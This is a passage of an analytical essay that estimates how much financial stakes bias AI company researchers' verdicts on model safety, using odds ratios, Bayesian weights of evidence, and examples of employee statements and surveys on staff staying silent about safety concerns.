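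### A range

If half of disinterested experts would call the model safe, a reasonable estimate is that 52% to 65% of shareholders would. Equity would then change the verdicts of 2 to 15 researchers in every 100. The low end matches the evidence on small payments. The high end is about what the two studies of shareholding authors give when weighted equally, and the role-playing experiments found a bias of about the same size without any large sums. The range reflects a judgment about which studies to trust and is not a statistical confidence interval. The share could be as high as 78%, but only if the least favourable study is right and its confounders don't matter.

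The range corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.08 to 1.86, which is the better measure when the evidence is less evenly balanced. If 20% of disinterested experts would call a model safe, these odds ratios imply that 21% to 32% of shareholders would. If 80% of disinterested experts would, they imply that 81% to 88% of shareholders would.

The range covers only the effect of the stake. The total gap between a company's staff and outside experts also includes the effect of selection, which could be larger.

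### How much a shareholder's verdict is worth

Suppose a neutral expert calls a safe model safe 90% of the time and calls an unsafe model safe 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing "safe" multiplies a listener's odds that the model is safe by 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. Hearing "unsafe" multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.70 / 0.10 = 7.

Now suppose a stake multiplies the expert's odds of saying "safe" by 3.53. For a safe model, those odds go from 9 to about 32, so the expert says "safe" 97% of the time. For an unsafe model, they go from 0.43 to 1.5, so the expert says "safe" 60% of the time. A "safe" verdict now raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only 0.97 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while an "unsafe" verdict lowers them by a factor of about 13.

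| Effect of the stake on the odds of saying "safe" | Weight of "safe" | Weight of "unsafe" | Chance the model is safe after hearing "safe", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 7.0 | 75% |
| × 1.08 (low end of the range) | 2.9 | 7.3 | 74% |
| × 1.86 (high end of the range) | 2.1 | 9.9 | 68% |
| × 3.53 (upper anchor) | 1.6 | 13 | 62% |

Within this range, the right discount is modest. A listener who starts at 50% should move to between 68% and 74% after a shareholder's reassurance, instead of the 75% they would reach without the discount. Even at the upper anchor, the reassurance carries some information.

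A model is more likely to be unsafe when a shareholder calls it unsafe than when a neutral expert does, because the stake makes shareholders less likely to raise false alarms. The neutral expert wrongly calls 10% of safe models unsafe, while the shareholder at the upper anchor does so for only 3%.

This assumes that the stake suppresses mistaken warnings as well as correct ones. If it only led people to explain away real problems, they might call 60% of unsafe models safe and still raise false alarms about 10% of safe ones. A warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.10 = 4, which is lower than a neutral expert's. A stake seems more likely to discourage any warning, true or false, but nobody has tested this.

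### When a warning pays

A warning loses its extra weight if it helps the person who gives it, as a claim that AI is dangerous but in good hands at their own company might. If such a stake multiplies the odds of saying "dangerous" by 3.53, the warning is worth about 3.2, compared with 7 from a neutral expert, and a reassurance gains weight.

Listeners often can't tell whether a warning costs the speaker money or makes them money. If the two are equally likely, a shareholder's warning has a weight as evidence of only about 4. Listeners can follow the rule of giving more trust to people who speak against their own interest only when they know what that interest is.

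How much an employee risks financially by giving a warning therefore depends heavily on its content. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more. That claim is about AI in general and would barely move the share price of a company as large as Google's parent. A DeepMind employee who said that DeepMind's next model was unsafe to sell would risk more.

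*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, is harder to classify. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Using those tools could lower the value of their shares. But they are not asking for a slowdown now, and a coordinated slowdown would restrain competitors too. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, which suggests that their staff risked little by signing. The statement probably deserves about as much weight as a neutral expert's warning, and little extra for going against the signatories' interests.

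### What would move the range

A typical Anthropic employee with about $10 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a delay lowered the share price by 2%, and might lose millions if a finding meant the company's best model could never be sold. Both sums are far larger than the payments researchers have studied in doctors. Larger stakes should raise the figure, possibly past 65%, but there is no good way to say by how much.

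**Agreement within a company.** Bias grows when people with the same stake decide together. Suppose 11 researchers vote independently on whether a release is safe. If each is 50% likely to say "safe", a majority says so 50% of the time. If each is 65% likely, a majority says so 85% of the time. At the low end of the range, the majority says "safe" only 55% of the time. Voting averages out individual mistakes, but not a bias that everyone shares.

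Colleagues don't form their views independently either. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found in 25 interviews that researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed self-improving AI with their colleagues, and their superiors encouraged it, while academics were consistently sceptical. The study suggests that both closeness to the technology and workplace culture may explain the difference. The view shared at these companies is partly alarming, so a company's culture won't always push towards reassurance.

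Agreement among AI workers can also look stronger than it is, because people may keep their concerns to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting, and 42% feared being blacklisted. An agency's own survey is weak evidence of how common this silence is, but it points to an effect that the predicted range of bias doesn't include, because an employee who sees the danger clearly and says nothing isn't biased.

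For both reasons, listeners should be careful about relying on the number of experts who agree. Five neutral experts who independently reached the verdict "safe" would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, while five independent shareholders at the upper anchor would multiply them by about 11. If the five shareholders had all adopted one shared opinion, they would multiply the odds by only 1.6, the same as a single shareholder.

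The estimate should be near the low end of the range when someone independent will soon test the researcher's judgment, and near or above the high end when no one can. If outside checks reduced the bias by 80%, as much as false passes fell among the Gujarat auditors, the high end would drop from 65% to 53%. Researchers who sincerely believe that a model is safe would probably change less than those auditors did.
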